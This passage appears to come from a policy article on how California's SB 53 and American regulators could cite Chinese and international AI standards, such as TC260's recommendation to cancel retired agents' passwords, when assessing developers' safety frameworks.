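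California's SB 53 offers another opening, because it requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. An ISO/IEC standard with Chinese content would clearly count as international. A Chinese framework cited alone would be easier to challenge, because the law does not specify which countries' national standards count. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could try cooperating with China first, since the federal government might move slowly.

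A regulator can also use a Chinese text more modestly, as evidence that a measure is known and possible. If an American developer said nobody could be expected to cancel a retired agent's passwords, a regulator could point out that TC260 recommended this in September 2026. The developer would still owe its duty under American law, but it would find it harder to claim nobody had thought of the measure.
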